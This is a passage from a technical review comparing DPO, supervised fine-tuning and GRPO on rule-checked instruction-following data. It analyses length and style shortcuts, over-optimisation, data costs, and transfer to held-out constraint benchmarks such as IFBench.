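Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and ∝ means "proportional to". The constraint does not appear in the formula. DPO favours any kind of response that is more common among the chosen than the rejected, and a β of 0.1 raises the ratio π_w/π_l to the tenth power.

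Consider 100 pairs. Sixty come from prompts with a maximum length, so the shorter response always wins. The other forty come from keyword rules, where the shorter response happens to win half the time. "The shorter one wins" therefore predicts 80 of the 100 labels. If the model learns only this, and gives the shorter response a margin of *m* in every pair, the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m).

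The loss is lowest, at 0.500, when the margin is log 4, or 1.39. This is 28% below the initial loss, and the model can reach it without learning to count words or include a keyword. With a β of 0.1, this margin means the shorter response has become about a million times more likely relative to the longer one. Training would normally stop well before that, but the calculation shows how a moderate correlation can produce a strong bias.

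The 20 exceptions do counteract the shortcut. At the shortcut's optimum, each has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for each of the other pairs. The real rules predict all 100 labels, so a model that can learn them will reduce the loss further, but it may still keep some of the shortcut. If the margin is the sum of one part for obeying the rule and another for brevity, the best value for the brevity part falls from 1.39 towards 0.69, rather than zero, as the rule part grows.

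In the sixty length-limited pairs, the shorter response always wins, so following the rule can't be told apart from being brief. Under a limit of 50 words, a 45-word answer beats a 70-word answer, but the pair doesn't show that a 10-word answer would be no better than the 45-word one. Pairs with a minimum length help because the longer response wins in those. Swapping responses between instructions, as IOPO does, is more precise. If the same two answers appear once with a limit of 50 words and once with a minimum of 60, their labels reverse, and length alone doesn't predict which answer is preferred.

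The source of the responses can provide another shortcut. If a stronger model writes most of the chosen ones, DPO can lower the loss by making that model's phrasing and layout more likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this on safety data in *More is Less*, training six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly.

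The resulting models were much less safe. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 56% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a set of harmful requests as fully harmful, compared with 16% when both responses in each training pair came from Llama itself and a reward model, trained to score responses, had picked the best and worst. This comparison exaggerates the effect of style, because the reward model also supplied information about safety that the GPT-4o pairs lacked. A fairer comparison uses the reward model in both cases, and when it picked from the responses of 11 models, the harmful share was 30%, still higher than 16%. The same ordering held for all six models, although some differences were only two or three points on 100 test prompts.

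Removing the obvious cues did not solve the problem. For Llama-2-7B, with chosen responses from the original dataset, the harmful share was 51%, compared with 49% after Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance. A developer who balances length and layout in rule-verified pairs may still leave other shortcuts. However, checker labels depend on what each response contains rather than on who wrote it, so the problem should be smaller when each model's responses include both passes and failures.

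### A rejected response counts as a whole

Suppose a prompt about the first ice rink has five constraints, including a ban on commas. One response names the right person, place and year and meets every constraint except the comma ban. If another response meets all five, a pipeline that requires chosen responses to satisfy every constraint will label the first one as rejected.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words and punctuation marks. DPO applies the same weight, σ(−m), to every term, so it pushes down the correct name and the numbered labels in the rejected response along with the comma. If the chosen response has the same name and labels, DPO also pushes them up, and the two effects partly cancel. They cancel exactly only in an opening that both responses share word for word, because there the model gives each word the same probability in both.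 If the chosen response gives the wrong year, nothing offsets the push against the correct year in the rejected response.

Over many pairs, features that are equally common on both sides should roughly cancel out, while the effect of the missing commas adds up. This is why DPO can still learn a rule from such coarse labels. However, the model needs many pairs to separate the rule from accidental differences, and it will also learn any consistent difference in accuracy between the two sides. MuSC's variant of DPO makes the training signal more selective by weighting some words more than others.

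### Over-optimisation and length

The idea of over-optimisation comes from work on methods other than DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second, imperfect model to predict its scores. Optimising too far for the imperfect model's score can lower the gold score.

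DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. In runs that allowed large drift, quality peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less affected than DPO.

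Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking the pairs predicted the win rate. One reason is that the loss covers only the responses in the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two pairs that compare the first response with the second but have opposite labels. DPO's loss is equally low whether the model splits its probability between those two responses or puts all of it on the third. Contradictory labels should be rare with a reliable checker, but the loss still doesn't directly limit the probability of responses outside the data.

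DPO can turn a small length bias in the preference data into a large one in the model's answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used two sets of human preferences. The chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 75.7 in one set, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the other. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this is partly because the DPO loss itself is sensitive to length. Its modified loss cut output length by 10–40% while improving performance.

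Park and colleagues add α(|y_c| − |y_r|) to the margin, where |y| is the length of a response and α is a positive number. A pair with a longer chosen response then starts with a larger margin and has less influence on training. At matched average lengths, this gave win rates 15 to 20 points higher than standard DPO with a large β. On pairs with a maximum word limit, where the chosen response is shorter, the same correction would strengthen the bias towards short responses, because the added term is negative and gives the pair more influence. Correcting for length also doesn't prevent over-optimisation in general. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it, win rates still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply.

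All these results on over-optimisation come from human preferences rather than rule-verified pairs. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) is somewhat closer, since it used arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check. DPO needed a larger β to avoid overfitting, and even with the best β it did no better than the SFT model on puzzles unlike those in training. Over-optimising for constraints would raise constraint satisfaction while lowering response quality, so a developer has to track both during training.

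### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Developers can improve a set of pairs by using better chosen responses or worse rejected ones. Pan and colleagues tested both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt by quality. The table gives the results on UltraFeedback, a large set of general prompts.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
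|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses largely determine how well DPO works. Replacing the best chosen responses with low-quality ones lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for replacing the worst rejected responses with high-quality ones. In a separate test with identical chosen responses, nearly halving the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points.

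This holds less clearly for constraints. IFEval scores in the table differ by at most 1.4 points after DPO. With the smaller Open Assistant 2 prompt set, better chosen responses raised the score from 66.5 to 72.3, but every version stayed below the model's score of 74.3 before DPO. Every version also improved on AlpacaEval 2, so general preference training can improve answers to open requests while making the model worse at satisfying constraints.

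The results also seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who did use rule-verified pairs and found that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen one. Pan and colleagues' formula suggests how both can be true. If chosen and rejected responses have almost the same distribution, the ratio π_w / π_l is close to 1 and DPO has little to learn from. Two responses from the same model that differ by one constraint are close to this case. Once the contrast is large enough, making the rejected response even worse adds little, which also matches Kim and colleagues' scores.

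In one setting, the rejected responses hardly matter. Pan and colleagues fixed the chosen responses in advance and sampled the rejected ones from the model as it trained. They show mathematically that, for a small β, each DPO step is then approximately an SFT step on the chosen responses plus a pull towards the reference model. Their measurements are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 74.5 on IFEval and 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 74.1 and 35.8.

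A developer might do something similar with a checker by pairing a fixed set of verified responses with the model's latest failures. The derivation assumes that the rejected responses are a random sample of the model's output, but here they would all be failures. The approximation should therefore be most accurate on hard prompts, where the model usually fails, and DPO may teach the model little more than SFT would on those prompts.

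## DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same checked data

SFT and DPO can both use responses checked against the same rules, but only DPO uses the ones that failed. To find out what the failures add, Kim and colleagues took four of their sets of rule-verified pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set twice, once with DPO on the complete pairs and once with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The model had written all the responses. Each chosen response met four constraints, and its rejected counterpart met one, two or three.

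The table gives the share of responses that met every constraint, first on IFEval and then on about 500 new prompts with six constraints each. Both tests use IFEval's constraint types, which differ from the 23 types in the training data.

| Training prompts and sampling | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, DPO | Six constraints, SFT | Six constraints, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.71 | 71.71 | 7.34 | 7.34 |
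| Four constraints, rejection sampling | 74.77 | 78.70 | 7.10 | 13.57 |
| Four constraints, tree search | 73.30 | 79.97 | 7.50 | 15.89 |
| Five constraints, rejection sampling | 74.75 | 79.08 | 7.74 | 13.42 |
| Five constraints, tree search | 73.87 | 78.47 | 6.68 | 15.25 |

On IFEval, DPO improved the model two to five times as much as SFT did. On the six-constraint prompts, SFT had almost no effect, while DPO roughly doubled the score.

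The doubling reflects a much smaller gain on individual constraints. Before training, the model met 64.4% of the constraints in these prompts. After SFT it met 64.1–65.6%, and after DPO 68.5–70.4%. Small gains per constraint compound when a response has to meet all six. If passes were independent, a rate of 64.4% per constraint would give about 7% fully correct responses, and a rate of 70.4% would give about 12%. The best DPO model reached 15.9%, so its passes must also have clustered in the same responses.

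Kim and colleagues trained the SFT model for three passes through the data with a learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the DPO model for one pass with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. These numbers don't show which model changed more, because the same learning rate can have different effects under different losses. Kim and colleagues report one setting for each method. A better setting might help SFT, although it would have to close a gap of four to seven points on IFEval to match DPO.

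### What the failures add

SFT's small gain is less surprising given that the model generated its own training data. Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own responses teaches it nothing on average, because the responses appear in the sample with the probabilities the model already assigns them. The model can therefore learn only from the checker's selection.

Suppose the model passes with probability *p*. Let g_pass be the average change in its weights that would make a passing response more likely, and g_fail the same for a failing response. Since an unfiltered sample has no effect on average,

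p × g_pass + (1 − p) × g_fail = 0.

SFT moves the model along g_pass. At its first step, DPO moves it along g_pass − g_fail, which by this equation equals g_pass / (1 − p). If the pairs are random samples of the model's passes and failures, the two methods therefore start in the same direction. Setting aside β and the learning rate, DPO's first update is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − p), which is 2.7 for a model that meets a 50-word limit five times in eight.

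The methods differ more in their optima. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. DPO's optimum, in the formula from Pan and colleagues, raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the power 1/β. Suppose a habit such as writing short sentences appears in 60% of passing responses and 40% of failing ones. SFT's optimum would show the habit 60% of the time. If half of the reference model's responses pass, DPO's optimum with a β of 0.1 would show it with odds of about 3,300 to 1.

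Real training stops long before that, but the calculation suggests why DPO gains more from the same pairs. On a new prompt, a model has to rely on habits that tend to accompany passing the checker, and DPO strengthens those habits far beyond their frequency in the data. It would also strengthen a habit that helps responses pass the checker but annoys the user.

### A study in which SFT did better

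Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built AutoIF, report the opposite order in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They mainly ask whether a model that follows an instruction once will still follow it after a small change to the prompt. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from 600 words to 610 could turn many passes into failures.

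To measure this, they wrote nine *cousin prompts* for each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the original, three add another formatting instruction, which the checker ignores, and three change a value in the constraint or, if it has no value, change the task. For example, one original asks for a blog post about sleeping well in at least 400 words, and one of its cousins asks for around 450.

Reliable@10 counts a group of ten prompts as a success only if the model passes the original and all nine cousin prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, passed 73.0% of the originals and 34.8% of the groups. When Qwen answered each original prompt ten times, it passed all ten times on 53.0% of them, so chance variation between responses explains only part of its drop.

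Dong and colleagues then tried to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more reliable. They generated a second pool of cousin prompts from IFEval and removed exact copies of the test prompts. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the 6,623 prompts with at least one passing response. SFT on passing responses raised reliable@10 from about 35% to more than 45%. Equally long SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered it slightly.

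DPO on the same cousin prompts did worse than SFT. Dong and colleagues show this only as a curve in an appendix and say that they can't draw conclusions about best practice from it. They suspect the cause is the rejected responses, which may be partly right. DPO makes the whole of a rejected response less likely, even if it meets two of three constraints.

That explanation is plausible but can't be sufficient, because Kim and colleagues' rejected responses also met some of the constraints and DPO still beat SFT. Their closest pairs give it some support, though. When the two independently sampled responses differed by a single constraint, DPO scored between 72.4 and 77.5 on IFEval, compared with 74.8 for SFT. The training sets differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but rejected responses that are nearly right could eliminate DPO's advantage over SFT.

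The way Dong and colleagues built their pairs is probably a bigger problem. If none of the responses to a prompt failed, they used the longest one as the rejected response. They don't report how often this happened. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed ten times out of ten on 85.6% of the original IFEval prompts. The cousin prompts are somewhat harder, and 16 attempts give more chances to fail than ten, but both responses probably passed in a large share of the pairs. Such pairs contain no information about the constraint and teach the model to prefer the shorter response, which is unhelpful for a test that includes minimum lengths.

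The source of the responses also favoured SFT. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passes 92.1% of IFEval prompts, compared with 73.0% for the model being trained, so SFT let a weaker model imitate a stronger one. In the DPO pairs, the stronger model had written both responses, so its general strengths appeared in both and largely cancelled out. Kim and colleagues' model had no stronger model to imitate. Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since SFT on high-quality chosen responses came close to DPO on general prompts.

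The learning rate and the use of LoRA may also have mattered. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, whereas Kim and colleagues used a rate for DPO that was a quarter of their SFT rate. Dong and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model and usually needs a higher learning rate than training the whole model. Even with LoRA, a rate that suits SFT can be too high for DPO.

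The test also favoured imitation, because the training and test prompts came from the same 541 originals. Rewording a prompt leaves its constraint unchanged, so an answer that passes on a training prompt would often pass on a test prompt too. Reliable@10 requires ten passes in a row, so it also magnifies small differences between models, as the six-constraint prompts do in Kim and colleagues' tests.

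The two studies therefore don't really conflict. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on a model's own passes and clear failures, where the main thing to learn is the difference between the two. Dong and colleagues compared imitating a better model with training on pairs in which often neither response had failed. A developer with access to a much stronger model has good reason to begin with SFT on that model's passing responses. Once the developer's own model produces the best samples available, its failures become more useful.

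### DPO against GRPO

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts, with the same constraints and checkers. They started both methods from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. One had been trained with SFT only, and the other with SFT and then DPO on general preference data. All the scores are strict.

| Starting model | Training on checked data | IFEval | IFBench |
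|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better in every comparison. Its lead was 8.9 and 10.0 points on IFEval, whose constraint types were among those used to build the training prompts, but only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, which tests held-out constraints.

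IFBench has 300 prompts, so if these scores count whole prompts, the two leads are about ten prompts and four prompts. A score near 29% has a standard error of about 2.6 points on this test, and Pyatkin and colleagues report one run for each combination. The smaller lead could easily be due to chance, and perhaps the larger one too, but the leads on IFEval are too large for chance to explain.

On IFBench, the starting model affected scores about as much as the training method. A model already trained with DPO scored 29.3 after further DPO, slightly higher than the SFT model scored after GRPO.

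It is less clear how much each run improved its starting model, because elsewhere in the paper Pyatkin and colleagues give IFEval scores of 72.8 and 81.1 for the two starting models without saying whether these are strict or loose. After DPO on checked pairs, the second model scored 79.67 in the table. This is a drop if the 81.1 is directly comparable, but it may be an improvement if the 81.1 is a loose score.

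The experiment used the same prompts and checkers for both methods, but different responses. DPO learned from responses that five other models had written before training, while GRPO learned from 16 new responses that the model itself generated for each prompt. GRPO's reward also gave partial credit, whereas every chosen response for DPO had to meet all the constraints. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues had good results from DPO on a model's own responses, and online DPO, which AutoIF used, would match GRPO's setup even more closely.

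The choice of prompts, however, put GRPO at a disadvantage. The pairing rule had left mostly easy prompts, and GRPO had to train on the same ones. Pyatkin and colleagues used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts without this filter for most of their other GRPO experiments.

The DPO runs also used a β of 5, far above the usual values. With the standard loss, a β this high would keep the model very close to its starting point. Once training had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of 2.7, the margin would be 5 and the pair's weight would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. But the original Tülu 3 training recipe divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, and a β of 5 is normal for that version of DPO. If Pyatkin and colleagues used the standard loss instead, their experiment understates what DPO can do.

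### DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning

Developers can run DPO and GRPO one after the other. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, models trained with GRPO scored 3.9 points higher on IFEval and 2.0 points higher on IFBench when they had first been trained with DPO than when they had not. The DPO stage used general preference data, so the comparison doesn't show whether rule-verified pairs would prepare a model equally well.

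The Allen Institute for AI found the same ranking while training Olmo 3, a family of open models it released in 2025. Reinforcement learning worked better when it started from a DPO model than from an SFT model. The institute also found that further SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a rejected one, made it better.

This contrast is sharper than the one Kim and colleagues found, because SFT helped their model a little on IFEval. Such a contrast can arise when the chosen response is better than the rejected one but worse than what the model would have written. Imitating the chosen response then makes the model worse, but the difference between the two responses still points towards better answers.

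However, the pairs for Olmo 3 contrast a strong model with a weak one, and no checker decided which response to prefer. The result shows that rejected responses can carry useful information, but not how well it works to pair responses that pass a check with ones that fail. Pairs from different models also carry a risk. In the safety experiments in *More is Less*, DPO on such pairs mostly taught the model to tell the sources of the responses apart.

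GRPO needs groups of responses with different rewards, which may be one reason DPO prepares a model well for it. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, if a model passes a hard prompt 2% of the time, 28% of groups of 16 will contain both passes and failures. If DPO first raises the pass rate to 10%, 81% of groups will. The benefit of running DPO first should be smaller when the reward counts the constraints met, because partial credit makes it rarer for all responses in a group to get the same reward.

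### How to divide a training budget

DPO also usually follows SFT, which raises the question of how much data each stage should get. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They varied the split between SFT examples and preference pairs on four tasks, including instruction following, which they scored on IFEval.

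Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. As the number of examples grew, a larger share of preference data worked better, often around three pairs for every SFT example. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. They don't report this result for instruction following. Dong and colleagues had more than 6,000 training prompts, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why SFT worked better in their experiment.

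Raghavendra and colleagues found that skipping SFT hurt results when they started from base models, which had learned to predict text but not to answer users. DPO alone did little for the smaller models on any task. In larger models it eventually improved instruction following, but it raised mathematics scores only modestly. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO raised scores on the mathematics test GSM8K by 15–20%, while instruction following improved more gradually.

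They attribute this to a difference in format. The mathematics data showed worked steps, whereas the base model often gave a bare answer, and DPO penalises large departures from the reference model. A little SFT teaches the model the format and makes it a better reference. Kim, Dong, Pyatkin and their colleagues all started with models that had already been through SFT, so this problem did not affect their comparisons.

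The exact split of the annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and the second stage may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the exercise with models of up to 14 billion parameters and with either DPO or GRPO as the second stage. With at least 5,000 examples, 55–75% of all possible splits scored within 10% of the best one on most tasks. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one from the same family, so a developer can use the small model to find a good split.

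A tolerance of 10% is generous, though. If the best IFEval score is 80, a score of 72 still counts as near-optimal. By that standard, Kim and colleagues' SFT score of 74.77 is near-optimal beside the DPO score of 78.70. The wide range makes the split easier to choose, but the choice of method may still affect the score.

### What checked data costs

Both budget studies count annotated examples, because annotation usually costs more than training. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each SFT answer from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference judgement. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 for an answer and $0.67 for a judgement. Under most of the price ratios they tried, spending the larger share of the budget on preference data worked best after some initial SFT.

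A checker makes the judgement almost free, so the cost of the data shifts to sampling responses. If each response passes with probability *p*, a developer needs on average 1/p responses to find one pass for SFT. Finding both a pass and a failure for DPO takes

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1.

On a hard prompt with a pass rate of 10%, SFT needs 10 responses on average and DPO needs 10.1, so obtaining the rejected response takes almost no extra sampling. On an easy prompt with a pass rate of 90%, SFT needs 1.1 responses and DPO still needs 10.1. DPO therefore requires much more sampling than SFT mainly on prompts that the model already passes most of the time.

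In practice, developers sample more than the minimum. Kim and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt, or about a million for their 15,900 four-constraint prompts, although half as many would have worked nearly as well. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt would generate about 254,000 in one pass through the same prompts. DPO therefore does not always require fewer generated responses, but developers can reuse its pairs to try other settings or train another model, while GRPO needs new responses for every run.

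Training itself is much cheaper with DPO than with GRPO. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost at about $0.0003 per example for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA, and at $0.00002 for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model. At the DPO rate, one pass through 31,751 pairs would cost about $10. Pyatkin and colleagues' GRPO runs took about a day on eight GPUs for every 2,000 steps. That is about 192 GPU-hours, or nearly $400 at $2 per GPU-hour. The difference would be smaller without LoRA, since updating all of a model's weights costs more. The DPO figure also excludes the cost of first running five models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, to answer every prompt.

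A developer who can run the checker whenever a user sends a request can also sample several responses and return one that passes. Dong and colleagues tested this without extra training. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored on reliable@10 with single answers. The gains levelled off at around 12 samples. This method works only if software can extract the constraints from the user's message, and it multiplies the compute needed for every answer. It may also return a passing answer over a better one that is a few words too long.

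## Whether the gains reach constraints the model was not trained on

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7 and 31.3. They attributed the gaps to overfitting to IFEval's 25 constraint types, because the two tests have the same format. If they are right, DPO on rule-verified pairs may improve compliance only with the kinds of rule that the pairs contain.

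*Tulu 3* (2024) had already reported a similar gap on IFEval-OOD, a test that closely resembles IFEval but shares none of its constraints. Tülu 3 8B scored 24.3 on it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26.1. The 70-billion-parameter versions reached only 27.8 and 34.5, so the gap remained in larger models.

### Overfitting or harder rules

IFBench scores could also be lower simply because its rules are harder. Pyatkin and colleagues chose many of them to be challenging, and using only words with a prime number of letters takes more planning than leaving out commas. The number of rules per prompt doesn't explain the lower scores. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) count one rule in 256 of IFBench's prompts and two in the other 44, whereas 236 of IFEval's 541 prompts have two or three.

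Scores within IFBench suggest that difficulty matters. Before training on any IFTrain constraints, a Tülu 3 model scored 45.3 on IFBench's counting rules, 13.3 on its sentence rules and 7.0 on its word rules. None of these rules appear in IFEval, so overfitting to IFEval doesn't explain why the scores differ so much.

Difficulty can't explain the differences between developers, though. Ai2 (2026), which built IFBench, reported in May that scores clustered by model family and didn't follow general capability. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, but Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Opus 4.7 was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on a broad index of capabilities. Developers' training goals therefore seem to matter a great deal. The lower scores may also reflect a choice to put the request ahead of a contrived rule when the two conflict.

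By November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed the test from its main index in June because it no longer separated the leading models. Models can clearly learn to follow these rules, but the scores are weak evidence of transfer because IFBench and its training set have been public since 2025, and developers can now train models on similar rules, as they did with IFEval.

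A real gain on held-out constraints can come from training on something other than constraints. Wei and colleagues trained two base models with GRPO on mathematics alone. Their average success rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points on IFEval, and by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench. However, the share of prompts that the models passed at least once in 32 attempts fell on both tests, by 3.7 to 11.4 points. The models became more consistent on prompts they could already pass, but could no longer pass some others. A rise of two or three points on IFBench is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to handle new rules, unless a control run on unrelated data shows a smaller rise.

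### What plain pass-or-fail pairs transfer

For DPO, the most direct evidence comes from *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. Li, Sun and colleagues train two models on several kinds of preference pairs, including plain rule-verified pairs and pairs from the AutoIF pipeline, and test them on the same benchmarks. Each DPO run uses about 12,000 pairs.

The table gives the share of prompts on which a response met every constraint. The IFEval column covers 108 prompts that Li and colleagues set aside for testing. GPT-4o-mini judged the FollowBench responses.

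| Model | DPO pairs | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Plain pass or fail | 75.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Plain pass or fail | 81.5 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AutoIF | 84.3 | 35.7 | 49.3 |

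Training on plain pairs didn't help on IFBench. Qwen lost 1.7 points (about five of the 294 prompts) and Llama gained 1.3 (about four), so neither change means much. The gains on IFEval were also small, at about five prompts for Qwen and one for Llama.

The fall on FollowBench is more worrying. Both models lost 4.7 points on a much larger test, so chance is a less likely explanation. FollowBench includes constraints on content, situation and style, so DPO on hard constraints may have made the models worse at following soft ones. Li and colleagues don't give separate scores for these categories, so the loss could also have come from the format prompts.

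Another possible explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses came from different models. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, wrote the chosen responses, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. The model could therefore lower its DPO loss by imitating DeepSeek's phrasing, as models did with GPT-4o's in the safety experiments in *More is Less*. Kim and colleagues avoided this by taking both responses from the model in training, and their DPO models improved on IFEval although none of its constraint types appeared in the pairs. Training on plain pass-or-fail pairs can therefore improve performance on new rules, although it did not in Li and colleagues' experiment.

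AutoIF's results support this. Its labels also come from checkers, yet it raised the IFBench score by 4.8 points for Qwen and 13.2 for Llama. Llama's gain on IFBench was more than three times its gain on IFEval. The most likely reason is that AutoIF generates many kinds of constraint instead of reusing a fixed list. However, some of those constraints may resemble IFBench's, and Li and colleagues don't report checking for overlap.

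They also tested From Complex to Simple, a method in which a stronger model corrects a weaker model's responses and the corrected versions become the chosen responses. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's IFEval score from 80.6 to 76.9 but raised its IFBench score from 22.5 to 33.7. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have rejected this training set despite its large gain on new rules.

### Pairs built from variants of an instruction

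Li and colleagues' method, cross-relational preference learning (CRPL), changes one constraint in an instruction and compares the sets of responses that satisfy the original and the variant. Either one set contains the other, the two partly overlap, or they have nothing in common. In the examples below, the original constraint is to use fewer than 50 words.

| Relation | Variant | How the two sets of answers compare |
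|---|---|---|
| Containment, tighter variant | Fewer than 40 words | Every answer that satisfies the variant satisfies the original |
| Containment, looser variant | Fewer than 70 words | Every answer that satisfies the original satisfies the variant |
| Partial overlap | Between 30 and 70 words | A 40-word answer satisfies both, a 20-word answer only the original, and a 60-word answer only the variant |
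| Disjoint | At least 60 words | No answer satisfies both |

DeepSeek-V3.1 writes the variants, and a separate checker for each constraint sorts responses into those that satisfy both instructions and those that satisfy only one. CRPL then pairs responses from different parts of the combined set. With the partly overlapping variant, answers of 20 and 40 words are both preferred to a 60-word answer under the original limit, while answers of 40 and 60 words are both preferred to a 20-word answer under the variant.

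Pairs from disjoint variants, like IOPO's swapped responses, make length alone a poor predictor of the label. A tighter variant adds near misses, such as a 45-word answer that would have met the original limit but loses to a 35-word answer under a limit of 40. The model has to learn where the limit lies, whereas a pair with answers of 20 and 200 words would teach it only to be brief.

Li and colleagues trained one set of models on variants of IFEval prompts and another on variants of 2,000 prompts from the training data released with IFBench. They also ran online DPO on the model's own responses.

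| Model | Source of prompts and responses | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | IFEval prompts, DeepSeek responses | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen | IFBench training prompts, DeepSeek responses | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen | IFEval prompts, model's own responses | 76.9 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama | IFEval prompts, DeepSeek responses | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
| Llama | IFBench training prompts, DeepSeek responses | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |
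| Llama | IFEval prompts, model's own responses | 85.8 | 27.6 | 52.5 |

The score of 90.7 isn't evidence of transfer to new rules, because Li and colleagues split IFEval's 541 prompts into 433 for training and 108 for testing, so the model practised on the same 25 constraint types that the test uses. The IFBench score is a better guide to transfer. Training with CRPL on IFEval prompts raised that score by 5.5 points for Qwen and 13.9 for Llama, but beat AutoIF by only two prompts in each case. AutoIF is slightly ahead when individual constraints are scored instead.

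CRPL has a clearer advantage on FollowBench, where both models improved with CRPL and got worse with plain pairs. But DeepSeek apparently wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses for CRPL, while plain pairs set DeepSeek's responses against those of a weaker model. Removing that difference in style between chosen and rejected responses might have prevented the decline even without CRPL's variants. A fair test would use plain pairs with both responses from DeepSeek, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

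The online runs avoid the problem because no stronger model supplies the responses. Qwen's gain on IFEval shrank from 19.5 points to 5.7, so imitating DeepSeek probably accounted for much of the original gain. Its gain on IFBench rose slightly to 6.8 points, and Llama still gained 5.1. The improvement on new rules therefore doesn't seem to depend on a stronger teacher, at least for Qwen.

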